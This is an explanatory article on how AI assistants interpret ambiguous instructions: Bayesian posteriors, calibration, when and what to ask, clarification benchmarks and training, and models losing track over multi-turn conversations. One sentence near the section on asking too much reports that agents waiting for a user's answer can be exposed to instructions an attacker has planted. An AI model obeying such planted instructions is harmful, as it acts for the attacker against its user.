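Most of the models barely improved after the first round, so Qiu and colleagues gave three of the smaller ones extra training. One version of each learned from an assistant that always recommended the right flight. Another learned from the Bayesian Assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy on new sets of flights, where random guessing would score 33%:

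| Who recommends | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no extra training | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |

The model learned more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, some of which were wrong, than from right answers, probably because the guesses always follow from the evidence. The right answer in an early round often depends on preferences the user hasn't revealed yet, so the model can't learn to predict it from the evidence.

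The training also carried over to other tasks. The Gemma model trained on the guesses chose the right hotel 66% of the time, compared with 37% for the untrained version. For real products in a simulated web shop, the figures were 73% and 54%. All of these models are now old, so their low scores without training may not reflect how well current models would do, but the comparison between the two kinds of training is still informative.

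*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined what the training had changed inside Gemma. The version trained on guesses matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers. The researchers could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models, more accurately in the version trained on guesses. Changing the estimates in that version partly changed its recommendations, which suggests that it uses them. The version trained on right answers held information about the user that its recommendations didn't reflect.

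Both trained models put more probability on their first choice than the Bayesian Assistant did, so even a model that has learned to pick the right flight may be overconfident in that choice.

### What each approach does best

The best argument for explicit calculation is that people can inspect and correct it. If the assistant reports that A has a probability of .51 because it started with a prior of .6, an overseer can object that this user often clears out whole folders, lower the prior, and see how much the answer changes. Explicit calculation also gives the assistant probabilities to weigh against the harm of a mistake. Qiu and colleagues found some support for having models interpret the user and leaving the calculation to software. When they asked the models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and had ordinary software choose the flight from those ratings, the choices were generally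 better than the models' own recommendations.

Learned interpretation is most useful where nobody can list the things a person might mean. Qiu and colleagues could build a Bayesian Assistant for flights with four features, but could not easily build one for a web shop, where a customer may want anything from a machine-washable shirt to a product that is easy to assemble. Language models are also trained on an enormous amount of human conversation, which no modeller could turn into a table of likelihoods.

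A learned interpreter can also handle inconsistent human behaviour better than an explicit calculation can. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their flight preferences and then choose flights. The choices often didn't match the stated preferences, and models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses predicted the choices better than the Bayesian Assistant itself did. Its calculation assumed that people always choose the flight that best fits their preferences, so careless choices led it to wrong conclusions. A version that allowed for occasional mistakes, as CLIPS does, might have done better, so the result counts more against that speaker model than against calculation in general.

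The untrained models also did well with these people in the first round, but they didn't improve after that. van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, explain that such models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everybody wants the cheapest flight. These assumptions work only for typical users.

### Why agreement is not probability

The sampled shares of .70, .25 and .05 estimate how often this model, with this prompt, would write each reading. The assistant instead needs the posterior probability that this user meant each reading, which the earlier calculation put at .51, .43 and .06.

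Chance explains part of the gap. A model with a 51% chance of producing A each time would still have about a 7% chance of producing it in at least 14 of 20 samples. Taking 2,000 samples would almost eliminate this error, but it would only measure more exactly how often the model produces A. Unlike the opinions of twenty independent people, the samples all come from the same model reading the same context, so if it misses something in the conversation, it may miss it every time.

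The shares also depend on the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its choices are, so they can change even when the user's intent does not. In the simplest case, where each reading is a single token, halving the temperature squares the probabilities before they are rescaled to add up to one. Shares of .70, .25 and .05 would become about .88, .11 and .005, and 20 samples would typically split 18, 2 and 0. At a temperature of zero, all 20 would normally give the same reading.

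A sample of human interpretations would be a better reference in some ways, and *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often use one to decide how varied a model's output should be. In the party game, people's guesses varied more than the models' did. But the share of listeners who choose a reading is also different from the probability that the speaker meant it. Even if 70% of readers took "Delete the old drafts" to mean A, most of the users who write it could mean something else.

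The calculated figures are not necessarily correct either, because their prior and likelihoods are invented. Which set is closer to the truth depends on what users actually mean.

### Checking against what users say they meant

An interpreter is *calibrated* if the readings it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. To check this, researchers would collect ambiguous instructions from real use and record the probability the assistant gives each reading before it acts. They would then ask users what they had meant before showing them the result, because seeing it could change their answers. The options would include "none of these". The sample has to include cases where the assistant was confident, because overconfidence does the most damage there.

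Grouping the cases by stated probability shows whether the assistant is too sure. If users confirm only 51 of the 100 readings that it rated at about .70, it is badly overconfident. Researchers can also score each set of probabilities with the *Brier score*:

$$S = \sum_r (p_r - y_r)^2$$

Here *y*ᵣ is 1 for the reading the user meant and 0 for the others, and lower scores are better. For the drafts example, the scores would be:

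| What the user meant | Sampled shares (.70, .25, .05) | Calculated (.51, .43, .06) |
|---|---|---|
| A | .155 | .429 |
| B | 1.055 | .589 |
| C | 1.455 | 1.329 |

One user's answer can't show which set of figures is more accurate. If the user meant A, the sampled shares score better only because they gave A a higher probability. Suppose that over 100 similar instructions, 51 users meant A, 43 meant B and 6 meant C. The sampled shares would then average .620 and the calculated figures .551, where lower is better. If the users had split 70, 25 and 5, the sampled shares would be better, averaging .445 against .514.

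If the model's probabilities are too extreme, developers can flatten them, using some users' answers to choose the amount and other users' answers to test the correction. They should check deletion requests separately from harmless ones, because good average calibration can hide overconfidence where mistakes are harmful. Errors in these probabilities also affect whether the assistant asks before acting.

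The flight experiment with 500 people comes close to such a check because it compared predictions with both what people said they wanted and what they chose. But it tested preferences rather than the meaning of an instruction, and it showed that people's accounts of what they want can be unreliable. A user who wrote "Delete the old drafts" without thinking about the other documents may not decide between A and B until somebody asks.

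## Deciding whether to ask, and what to ask

An assistant that doesn't know which drafts the user meant can ask a *clarifying question*, so that the user chooses between the readings before the assistant acts. An assistant that never asks will eventually delete the wrong files. But every question interrupts the user, who presumably handed over the task to have less to think about, so asking every time is annoying.

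### When a question is worth the interruption

Let *p* be the posterior probability of the most likely reading, *L* the loss if the assistant acts on a wrong reading, and *c* the cost of a question. An assistant that acts on its best guess is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. An assistant that asks pays *c* and, if the answer settles the matter, makes no mistake. It should therefore ask when

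$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

The loss and the cost have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time.

In the drafts example, the posterior was .51 for reading A (the drafts of the grant report), .43 for B (every draft from before this year) and .06 for C (all but the newest versions). Acting on A would be wrong with probability .486. Suppose, again for illustration, that asking a question has a loss of 2 and permanently deleting the wrong files has a loss of 100. The expected loss from acting is 48.6, so the assistant should ask. If it can move the files to a recycling bin instead, the loss from a mistake might be only 3. The expected loss is then 1.46, and the assistant should go ahead and report which files it moved. The report is essential, because the loss is only this small if the user notices the mistake before the bin empties. Moving the files to the bin also has to be an acceptable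 way to do the task, which it isn't if the user wants confidential drafts destroyed.

Overconfidence raises the loss at which an assistant starts to ask. In the earlier example of sampled readings, A's share was .70, which implies a .30 chance of a mistake. An assistant that relied on this figure would ask only when the loss from a mistake exceeds 2 / .30, or about 6.7. The correct threshold is 2 / .486, or about 4.1, so the assistant wrongly acts without asking when the loss is between the two. That range is narrow, and the assistant would ask before a permanent deletion under either threshold. But an assistant that was 99% sure of A would ask only if the loss exceeded 200, so it would delete the files without asking.

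The rule assumes that the assistant will act on the right reading once it has an answer. If it still has a probability *q* of acting on the wrong one, asking prevents only some of the mistakes, and is worthwhile when (1 − *p* − *q*)*L* > *c*. With *q* at .10, the benefit of asking before a permanent deletion falls from 48.6 to 38.6, so asking is still worthwhile. When *L* is 4.5, however, the benefit falls from about 2.2 to 1.7, and a question that was just worth asking no longer is.

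The rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the grant drafts are all from last year, so B covers everything A covers and more. If the assistant permanently deletes A's files and the user meant B, some drafts remain and the user can have them deleted later, a loss of perhaps 3. If the user meant C, the assistant has destroyed the newest version of the grant report, a loss of 100. The expected loss from acting on A is then .43 × 3 + .06 × 100, or about 7. Asking is still better, but most of the danger comes from C, the reading the assistant thought least likely. The assistant could also delete the files that all three readings cover and ask only about the rest, so that it can start before the user answers.

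### Which question to ask

A good question splits the likely readings. Its *expected information gain* is the average reduction in uncertainty that an answer would bring, in bits. If *H* is the entropy of the readings (the measure of uncertainty used earlier for sampled readings), the gain from a question *q* with possible answers *a* is

$$G(q) = H(R) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,H(R \mid q, a)$$

The three readings of "Delete the old drafts" have an entropy of 1.25 bits. If the assistant asks, "Only the grant report's drafts?", the user says yes with probability .51, which leaves no uncertainty. If the user says no, reading B has a probability of .88 and reading C has .12, which leaves .52 bits. The average uncertainty after the answer is .49 × .52, or about .25 bits, so the question removes 1.00 bit on average. The table shows the same calculation for other questions, along with the chance that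 the assistant would still act on the wrong reading after one answer.

| Question | Expected gain (bits) | Chance of a mistake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Only the grant report's drafts?" | 1.00 | .06 |
| "Every draft from before this year?" | .99 | .06 |
| "All but the newest versions?" | .32 | .43 |
| All three readings, for the user to choose from | 1.25 | 0 |

Asking about the newest versions helps little because the answer is almost certainly no, and a no would leave A and B about as hard to tell apart as before.

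Information gain can favour a useless question, because it counts uncertainty about readings that call for the same action. In the earlier case of a folder with only last year's grant report drafts, asking "Only the grant report's drafts?" gains 1.00 bit, but the assistant would delete the same files after either answer. Asking about the newest versions gains only .32 bits, but it could keep the assistant from deleting a file by mistake. That question is also worth asking before a permanent deletion, since a .06 chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 6, which is more than the loss of 2 from asking. An assistant can avoid this problem by grouping the readings by action before it calculates the gain.

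Some recent methods focus more directly on the consequences of the user's answer. Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, use the value of information to choose questions and decide when to stop asking. They also separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses prompts alone to separate confidence in an action from uncertainty about the request, and reports that this improves clarification. This makes sense, because asking which files the user meant doesn't help an assistant that doesn't know how to delete a locked file.

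The formula leaves out the user's effort. A question with three options takes longer to read than a yes-or-no question, so its penalty should be higher than 2. But an assistant that starts with "Only the grant report's drafts?" will need a second question whenever the answer is no. It asks 1.49 questions on average, for an average penalty of about 3, so the three-option question is better if its penalty is lower than that.

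A question is also less useful if the user misreads it or answers unclearly. If the user misreads the yes-or-no question one time in ten, its information gain falls from 1.00 to 0.53 bits. A user who replies "the old ones, obviously" has told the assistant almost nothing.

### Noticing that something is missing

An agent has to recognise that a request is incomplete before it can ask a useful question about it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 *issues*, which are programmers' bug reports or requests for changes, from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that uses automatic tests to check solutions. GPT-4o wrote a short version of each issue that left out much of the detail. The agents received either the full or the short version and could ask a simulated user questions. The researchers tried three prompts, which ranged from permission to ask (neutral)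 to a statement that asking was critical to success (strong).

| Model | Prompt | Correct decisions | Asked although nothing was missing | Didn't ask although something was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 74% | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 84% | 24% | 9% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | All three | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 52% | 93% | 6% |

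Qwen never asked and Llama nearly always did, so both were right about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 89% of its decisions correct, but that measure counts a needless question and a missed one as equally bad, so it is not the best way to choose an agent that will delete files. In the permanent deletion example, a needless question adds a loss of 2, while a missed one adds 46.6 (the expected loss of 48.6, minus the 2 saved by not asking). The older Sonnet 3.5 makes more errors overall than Sonnet 4 but misses half as many needed questions. If half of the requests are unclear, an agent with Sonnet 3.5's error rates would have avoidable losses of about 2.3 per request, compared with about 4.2 for one with Sonnet 4's.

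In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions, to test how well they used the answers. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full issues. Sonnet 3.5 reached up to 80%, but Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1 reached only 59% and 54%. Qwen asked about six questions per issue and Sonnet 4 about four, yet they extracted nearly the same amount of information. The Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. Deepseek often asked for implementation details that a user might not know.

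Those models are now old, but separating the decision to ask from the rest of the job still seems to help. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, also used shortened SWE-bench issues, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent wrote the code while another monitored the work for missing information. They solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could ask. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article for users of OpenAI's Codex, reports the paper's baselines as 54.8% with no questions and 70.4% with the full issue, so the pair did almost as well as an agent given the full issue.

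The article's other figures suggest that the pair also asked about the right tasks. They asked nothing on 31.2% of the tasks and solved 76.9% of those, almost the same as the 77.6% solved by an agent that couldn't ask. They solved 66.0% of the remaining tasks, where the overall baseline implies that such an agent would have solved only about 44%. With Kimi K2.6 as the model, the pair solved the same 69.4% overall, but asked on 87% of tasks and averaged 8.7 questions. The tasks may understate the value of asking, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues name leaked test data as one possible reason why some models did well on short issues without help, and a model can't remember the missing details of a private project.

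*CONTRA* (October 2026) suggests that the problem is not yet solved. The paper tested agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller GPT-5-mini on another set of unclear coding tasks. It reports that both plain prompting and Edwards and Schuster's method often miss necessary questions. Its own method generates many possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change what the code does. With a limit of five questions, this method gave the best balance between finding necessary questions and avoiding needless ones for all four agents. The people who built the method also ran the comparison, but the result fits the earlier point that a question is only worth asking if the answer would change the action.

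### Searching instead of asking

Looking for the missing information is often better than asking, since it requires no effort from the user, but it works only if the information can be found. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, using DiscoBench, a set of 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, that each require several steps of web searching. They made one to three steps of each question unclear, 463 in total. A description might fit several people, leave open which version or ranking standard applied, or contain a factual error. When an agent asked about the problem, a simulated user gave it a prepared clue.

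The best of eleven models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly when the prompt didn't warn it about ambiguity. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 40.8% correctly, but 81.0% on versions without the ambiguity. Adding a warning to the prompt raised the average for ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. The warning improved their detection of unclear steps much more than their accuracy, which means that many failures had causes other than missing the ambiguity. With the warning, Claude Opus 4.7 detected more of the ambiguities but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

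Noticing a gap in an instruction and phrasing a good question about it are separate skills. Without a warning, Qwen3.6-Max asked only seven questions per hundred tasks, but nearly 95% of them were good. MiniMax-M2.7 asked almost nine times as often, and its questions were less useful.

Tao and colleagues then compared what agents did at the unclear steps:

| What the agent did | Steps it got right |
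|---|---|
| Guessed without much searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |

The paper suggests that the agents that searched repeatedly had often noticed several candidates but failed to ask about them. This is plausible, but the agents chose when to search and may have searched most on the hardest steps, which alone could explain why more searching went with worse results. The advantage of asking is too large to explain this way, although the clue was designed to single out the right answer. Taken at face value, asking reduced the chance of a mistake by 36.9 percentage points compared with guessing, so it would be worthwhile whenever a mistake is more than about 2.7 times as bad as asking a question.

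The Sonnet models did well to search first because a codebase contains many of the details that a programmer leaves out. In DiscoBench, a search can show that three people fit a description but not which one the user had in mind. Similarly, an assistant can look up the dates of the drafts without asking anyone, but it can't learn from them whether the user meant A or B.

### How many turns it takes

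The number of times an assistant interrupts matters, as well as the number of questions it asks. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three unclear versions of each of 750 clear programming problems. One omitted the goal, one omitted technical requirements, and one replaced a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". GPT-4o solved 89.0% of the clarified problems and 8.9% of the unclear ones. Some drop is to be expected, because nobody can reliably write a program without knowing what it is for. The vague terms caused the most failures, perhaps because an instruction with a vague word in it still looks complete.

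Li and colleagues then told eleven agents to ask about what was missing. These are four of the results:

| Agent | Missing requirements recovered | Average turn in which it recovered them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.40 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 39.6% | 1.58 |

GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message, while Qwen might ask about the data type, wait for the answer, and only then ask about the sorting order. The average-turn metric counts only what the agent recovered, so an agent that stops early looks efficient, as Aider does here. Every problem in ClarEval was unclear, so the benchmark also can't measure whether an agent asks unnecessary questions when instructions are already complete.

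An agent can't always ask all its questions at the start, though. *HiL Bench*, another benchmark for agents that work with people, includes gaps that appear only after the work has begun. According to the Codex article, the pair of agents in Edwards and Schuster's experiment asked most of their questions in the early and middle stages. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it had probably already committed to an approach.

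### Training models to ask

Common training methods do little to encourage models to ask questions. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, point out that these methods mostly reward a single response, and a question doesn't complete the task by itself. Models trained to continue text also tend to fill in missing details. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Ask*, found that agents often made up information that a software tool needed and the user hadn't given.

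The simplest remedy is to train a model on examples of good clarification. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) did this for programming. On problems that needed clarification, the trained model asked for it 63.6% of the time, and its rate of good questions was 51.9%, more than double that of the untrained models. But training on examples doesn't teach the model how useful an answer would be.

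Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a larger agent. During training, the researchers know the user's true goal *g*, written out as text. They measure how probable the model finds that text before and after a question *q* and its answer *a*, given the context *x*:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{n}\big[\log P(g \mid x, q, a) - \log P(g \mid x)\big]$$

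Dividing by *n*, the number of tokens in the goal, keeps long goals from dominating. The reward is zero for not asking and negative for a question that makes the true goal look less probable.

In the drafts example, if the assistant offers all three readings and the user picks one, the probability of that reading rises to 1. The reward, measured in bits and without dividing by length, is .96 if the user meant A, 1.22 if they meant B and 4.13 if they meant C. Weighted by the probability of each reading before the user answered, these rewards average 1.25 bits, which equals the expected information gain. The model can therefore learn to ask informative questions from many individual conversations without calculating the average itself.

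Deng and colleagues tested the method on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Averaged over five agents, the trained model raised the share of completed tasks from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. In the weakest setup examined in detail, success rose only from 15.4% to 17.8%, but the same agent completed just 18% of tasks when it had the full instructions from the start, so missing information was not its main problem. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that another model judged to be good, success fell to 13.2%, lower than when the agent asked nothing. These differences are uncertain because there were only 165 test tasks, but they are a reason to be wary of rewarding questions for sounding sensible.

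CollabLLM rewards a question for what happens later in the conversation. The model produces several possible responses, and a language model playing the user continues the conversation from each. The reward for a response is the average score of the conversations that follow it:

$$\text{score} = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\,1) + \text{interactivity}$$

The token penalty, scaled by λ, represents the user's effort, and another language model rates the interactivity. If a question about tone leads to a better article two turns later, the question gets some of the credit.

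In simulated conversations, the trained version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 16.5% of difficult mathematics problems correctly, compared with 12.5% for the original model when a prompt encouraged it to ask questions. Interactivity rose much more, but the training had rewarded that directly. Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with either the trained model, CollabLLM, or a model without this training. CollabLLM increased their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. The study with real users matters more than the simulated scores because it didn't rely on assumptions about how people would answer.

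### Simulated users and shortened tasks

Most of the other evidence does depend on that assumption. The simulated users already have a definite goal and a written answer, which they give when an agent asks appropriately. In ClarEval, the user is a script that looks up the reply in a table. In Ambig-SWE, GPT-4o plays the user and is given the full issue and told which files need changing, though it replies that it doesn't have the information if a detail is missing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues accept that real users may be less cooperative. A real user may misunderstand the question, answer half of it, or not have decided, like the manager in the Henderson account example.

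The simulated user's behaviour also affects what a model learns. Deng and colleagues found that if the user revealed the goal in reply to a generic question, the model could earn a high reward without learning to ask well. They therefore used a strict version that answered only specific, relevant questions. But real people often volunteer useful details when asked "Could you tell me more?", and a model trained with the strict user may never learn that such a question can work.

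Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that real issues people had judged incomplete contained more code, error messages, file references and unfinished thoughts than the issues GPT-4o had shortened. This difference probably biases the results in two ways. Agents may miss more gaps in real requests, because a short issue with no technical detail is easy to recognise as incomplete. Asking may also help less than it did in the experiment, because a real user's pasted error message can help an agent guess correctly. The researchers didn't use the naturally incomplete issues because these had no verified complete versions, which they needed to measure how much the missing information mattered.

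ClarEval's check of whether its instructions are realistic is less informative. Two experts rated 50 of the instructions at 4.12 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.25 for real questions from programmers. The difference was not statistically significant, but a sample of 50 can easily miss a modest difference. An instruction can also sound natural while leaving out things that no real person would omit. A more convincing test would use unedited requests and have the people who wrote them answer the agents' questions.

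### Asking too much

Agents can also fail by asking when they shouldn't. *HiL Bench* claims that "asking too much is just as costly as not asking enough", since an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. That is true of fifty questions, but which mistake is worse depends on the stakes. With the illustrative numbers from the drafts example, asking before each of 100 moves to the recycling bin would produce a total loss of 200, compared with about 146 for acting and reporting. For 100 permanent deletions, the loss from asking would still be 200, but the loss from acting without asking would be 4,860. A developer who has to err toward asking too much or too little should choose between them separately for each kind of action.

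Extra questions can also make the work worse. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, success rose from about 15% to over 21% at moderate limits, then levelled off or fell at higher ones. They suggest that redundant exchanges distract the agent. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging questions sometimes made the model ask when it already had the information. Users probably also get worse at answering as the questions add up. Somebody who has confirmed twenty harmless file moves may confirm the next request without reading it, even if it is for a permanent deletion.

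A question can hold up the work for hours if the user is away, which makes it more useful to finish the parts that don't depend on the answer. *ASPI* found in tests of ten models that waiting for an answer can also expose an agent to instructions an attacker has planted.

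## Keeping track of intent over many turns

An assistant also learns from messages it didn't ask for. After "Delete the old drafts", the user might mention a deadline, complain that the wrong files were deleted, or ask for help with a slide deck. The assistant has to work out whether each new message is further evidence about the same goal, a revision of that goal, or the start of a new one. Everything said so far counts if the user is still explaining the same goal, but some of it is out of date if they have changed their mind. If they have moved on to a new goal, most of it no longer matters, although a standing rule such as "ask me before you delete anything" probably still applies.

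A probability calculation can allow for this by including a chance *h* that the goal has changed since the last message:

$$P_{\text{next}}(r) = (1-h)\,P(r \mid \text{earlier messages}) + h\,P_{\text{new}}(r)$$

*P*<sub>new</sub>(*r*) is the probability of reading *r* if the user has a new goal. Suppose the assistant is 94% sure of reading B (every draft from before this year), and after an hour there is a 30% chance that the user has a different clean-up in mind, for which all three readings are equally likely. The probability of B falls to .7 × .94 + .3 × .33, or about .76, before the user types anything. Words such as "actually" or "next" should raise *h*, and "I mean" should lower it.

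*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that 36.4% of users' turns in real conversations with language models were self-contained. This suggests that treating every message as a continuation would often be wrong. The figure isn't an estimate of *h*, though, because a self-contained message can still concern the same goal.

### How two people settle on a name

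People use the turns of a conversation to agree on what their words refer to. In *Referring as a Collaborative Process* (1986), Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had eight pairs of students sort 12 abstract figures. One student described the figures, without pointing, so that the other could put a matching set in the same order. Each pair did this six times, and the describers used about 41 words per figure the first time and about 8 the last time. One describer first called a figure a person who was ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater".

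The pairs worked out these names together. One student would offer a description, and the other would accept it, ask for more detail or suggest something better. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that the pairs were keeping their *joint* effort low. A speaker can therefore sensibly offer a rough description and let the listener help fix it, which may take less work than finding the perfect wording first.

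A user may likewise sensibly start with a vague instruction, expecting to refine it later. This plan fails if the assistant does something irreversible before the user can respond. A name that two people have settled on, such as "the ice skater", is useless to anyone who no longer has the earlier conversation, including an assistant whose software has deleted it.

### Working through a correction

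Suppose the assistant acted on reading A and moved the grant report's drafts to the recycling bin. The user looks at the folder and says, "Not those, the ones from last year." The posterior from the first message now serves as the prior for the second:

$$P(r \mid m_1, a_1, m_2) \propto P(r \mid m_1)\,P(m_2 \mid r, m_1, a_1)$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two messages and *a*₁ is what the assistant did in between. The likelihoods are again illustrative.

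| Reading | Before the correction | Likelihood of the correction | Product | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: grant report drafts | .51 | .02 | .010 | .05 |
| B: drafts from before this year | .43 | .5 | .215 | .94 |
| C: all but the newest versions | .06 | .05 | .003 | .01 |

The likelihood depends on the assistant's action because "those" refers to the files it moved. Acting on A gave the assistant no evidence that the user meant A, but it made the reply "Not those" evidence against A. If the assistant had acted on B, the same reply would have counted against B. The likelihood for A is small but not zero, because a user who meant A might have misread the list of moved files.

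The .94 is too high if the list of readings is incomplete. Taken literally, "the ones from last year" leaves out the draft from two years ago, which B includes. The user could also mean only the grant report's drafts from last year. As before, the assistant can start with the files that all these readings include.

It also matters whether the user is correcting the assistant or has changed their mind, because only a correction is evidence about how this user talks. In both cases the next step is the same, and includes taking this year's grant drafts out of the bin. If the user meant B all along, they use "old" to refer to dates, and the assistant should give B a higher likelihood next time. If they meant A and then changed their mind, the assistant read them correctly and has no reason to change its speaker model.

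### Giving a model the task in pieces

The students in the figure experiment needed fewer words as they went on, but language models often do worse over a long conversation, at least when the user supplies the requirements one at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took complete tasks from existing tests and split each into pieces. One was a maths problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the numbers in later messages. An assistant that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, when the right answer is five.

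A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with about 100 tasks of each kind and ten runs per task. They also gave the models all the pieces in a single list, to check whether rewording the task had made it harder. These are the scores for GPT-4.1, out of 100:

| Task | Original task | All pieces in one list | One piece per message |
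|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, performance stayed at 95.1% of the original when the pieces came in a single list, but fell by 39% on average when they came one per message. Rewording therefore explains little of the drop. The scoring even favoured the long conversations, because a model could answer after every message and the researchers counted its best attempt.

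The conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) separates lost ability from lost reliability. *Aptitude*, a measure of how well a model does on its good runs, is the 90th percentile of its ten scores on a task. *Unreliability* is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the task came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same task were about 50 points apart.

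Saying that models mostly lose reliability makes the problem sound milder than it is. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that succeeds in only two runs out of ten still has an aptitude of 100 under the usual way of calculating percentiles, so a model that used to succeed every time would show no loss of aptitude. The distinction between aptitude and reliability is still useful because it means that trying again often works, but that doesn't help a user who has only one conversation.

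The experiment used a simulated user, and each task had a fixed answer. Real people seldom give requirements one at a time, but even splitting a task into two pieces caused a large drop with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Laban and colleagues think they probably underestimated the problem, since their simulated users never changed their minds or gave up, and always eventually supplied everything the model needed.

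### Newer models and competing explanations

Newer models still have the problem, but estimates of its size vary. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on the Python tasks.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the six kinds of task with five models and counted only the final answer. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop for GPT-5.2, from about 91% to 48.5%, but it used only the four pass-or-fail tasks, where scores can fall further than they can on captions and summaries. That probably doesn't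 explain the whole difference, so a single figure for how much models lose would be misleading.

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the models' tendency to offer complete solutions too soon, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those solutions when new information arrived. In the snowball example, a model would adjust its guess of "three hours" instead of discarding it. They also found that models gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and that long replies introduced more assumptions. The two reasoning models they tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, possibly because their replies were longer.

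Liu and colleagues argue that models can still do the task but have misunderstood what the user wants. A model that is missing information guesses that the user wants what an average user would. It then treats the user's next fragment as approval of its guess, when the user may have meant to correct it. They think guessing early is rational for a model whose training rewarded helpful answers and penalised evasive ones.

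This fits well with early commitment, since a model that answers too early has usually settled on an interpretation too early. Their stronger claim, that larger or better-trained models cannot close the gap because the user has left information out, is less convincing. The user has supplied every piece by the last message, and models do nearly as well with a list of those pieces as with the original task, so they have the information but use it badly.

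*Found in Conversation* (2026) also counts against the stronger claim. It describes training models to hold back from answering in the early turns, then answer at the end as they would if given the complete task at once. The paper reports that this largely closes the gap for five models, though its test sets have only about 100 tasks of each kind.

Li and colleagues tested whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. The average score rose only from .550 to .577, recovering roughly a seventh of the average loss of about .19 from splitting the tasks. This suggests that the earlier replies were not the main problem.

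The average effect was small because large gains and losses partly cancelled out. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. It improved results on tasks that involved calling software tools and worsened them on coding tasks, perhaps because a programmer's later messages build on code the assistant has already written. Lengthening the replacement text to match the original replies made almost no difference, so the benefit doesn't come simply from a shorter history.

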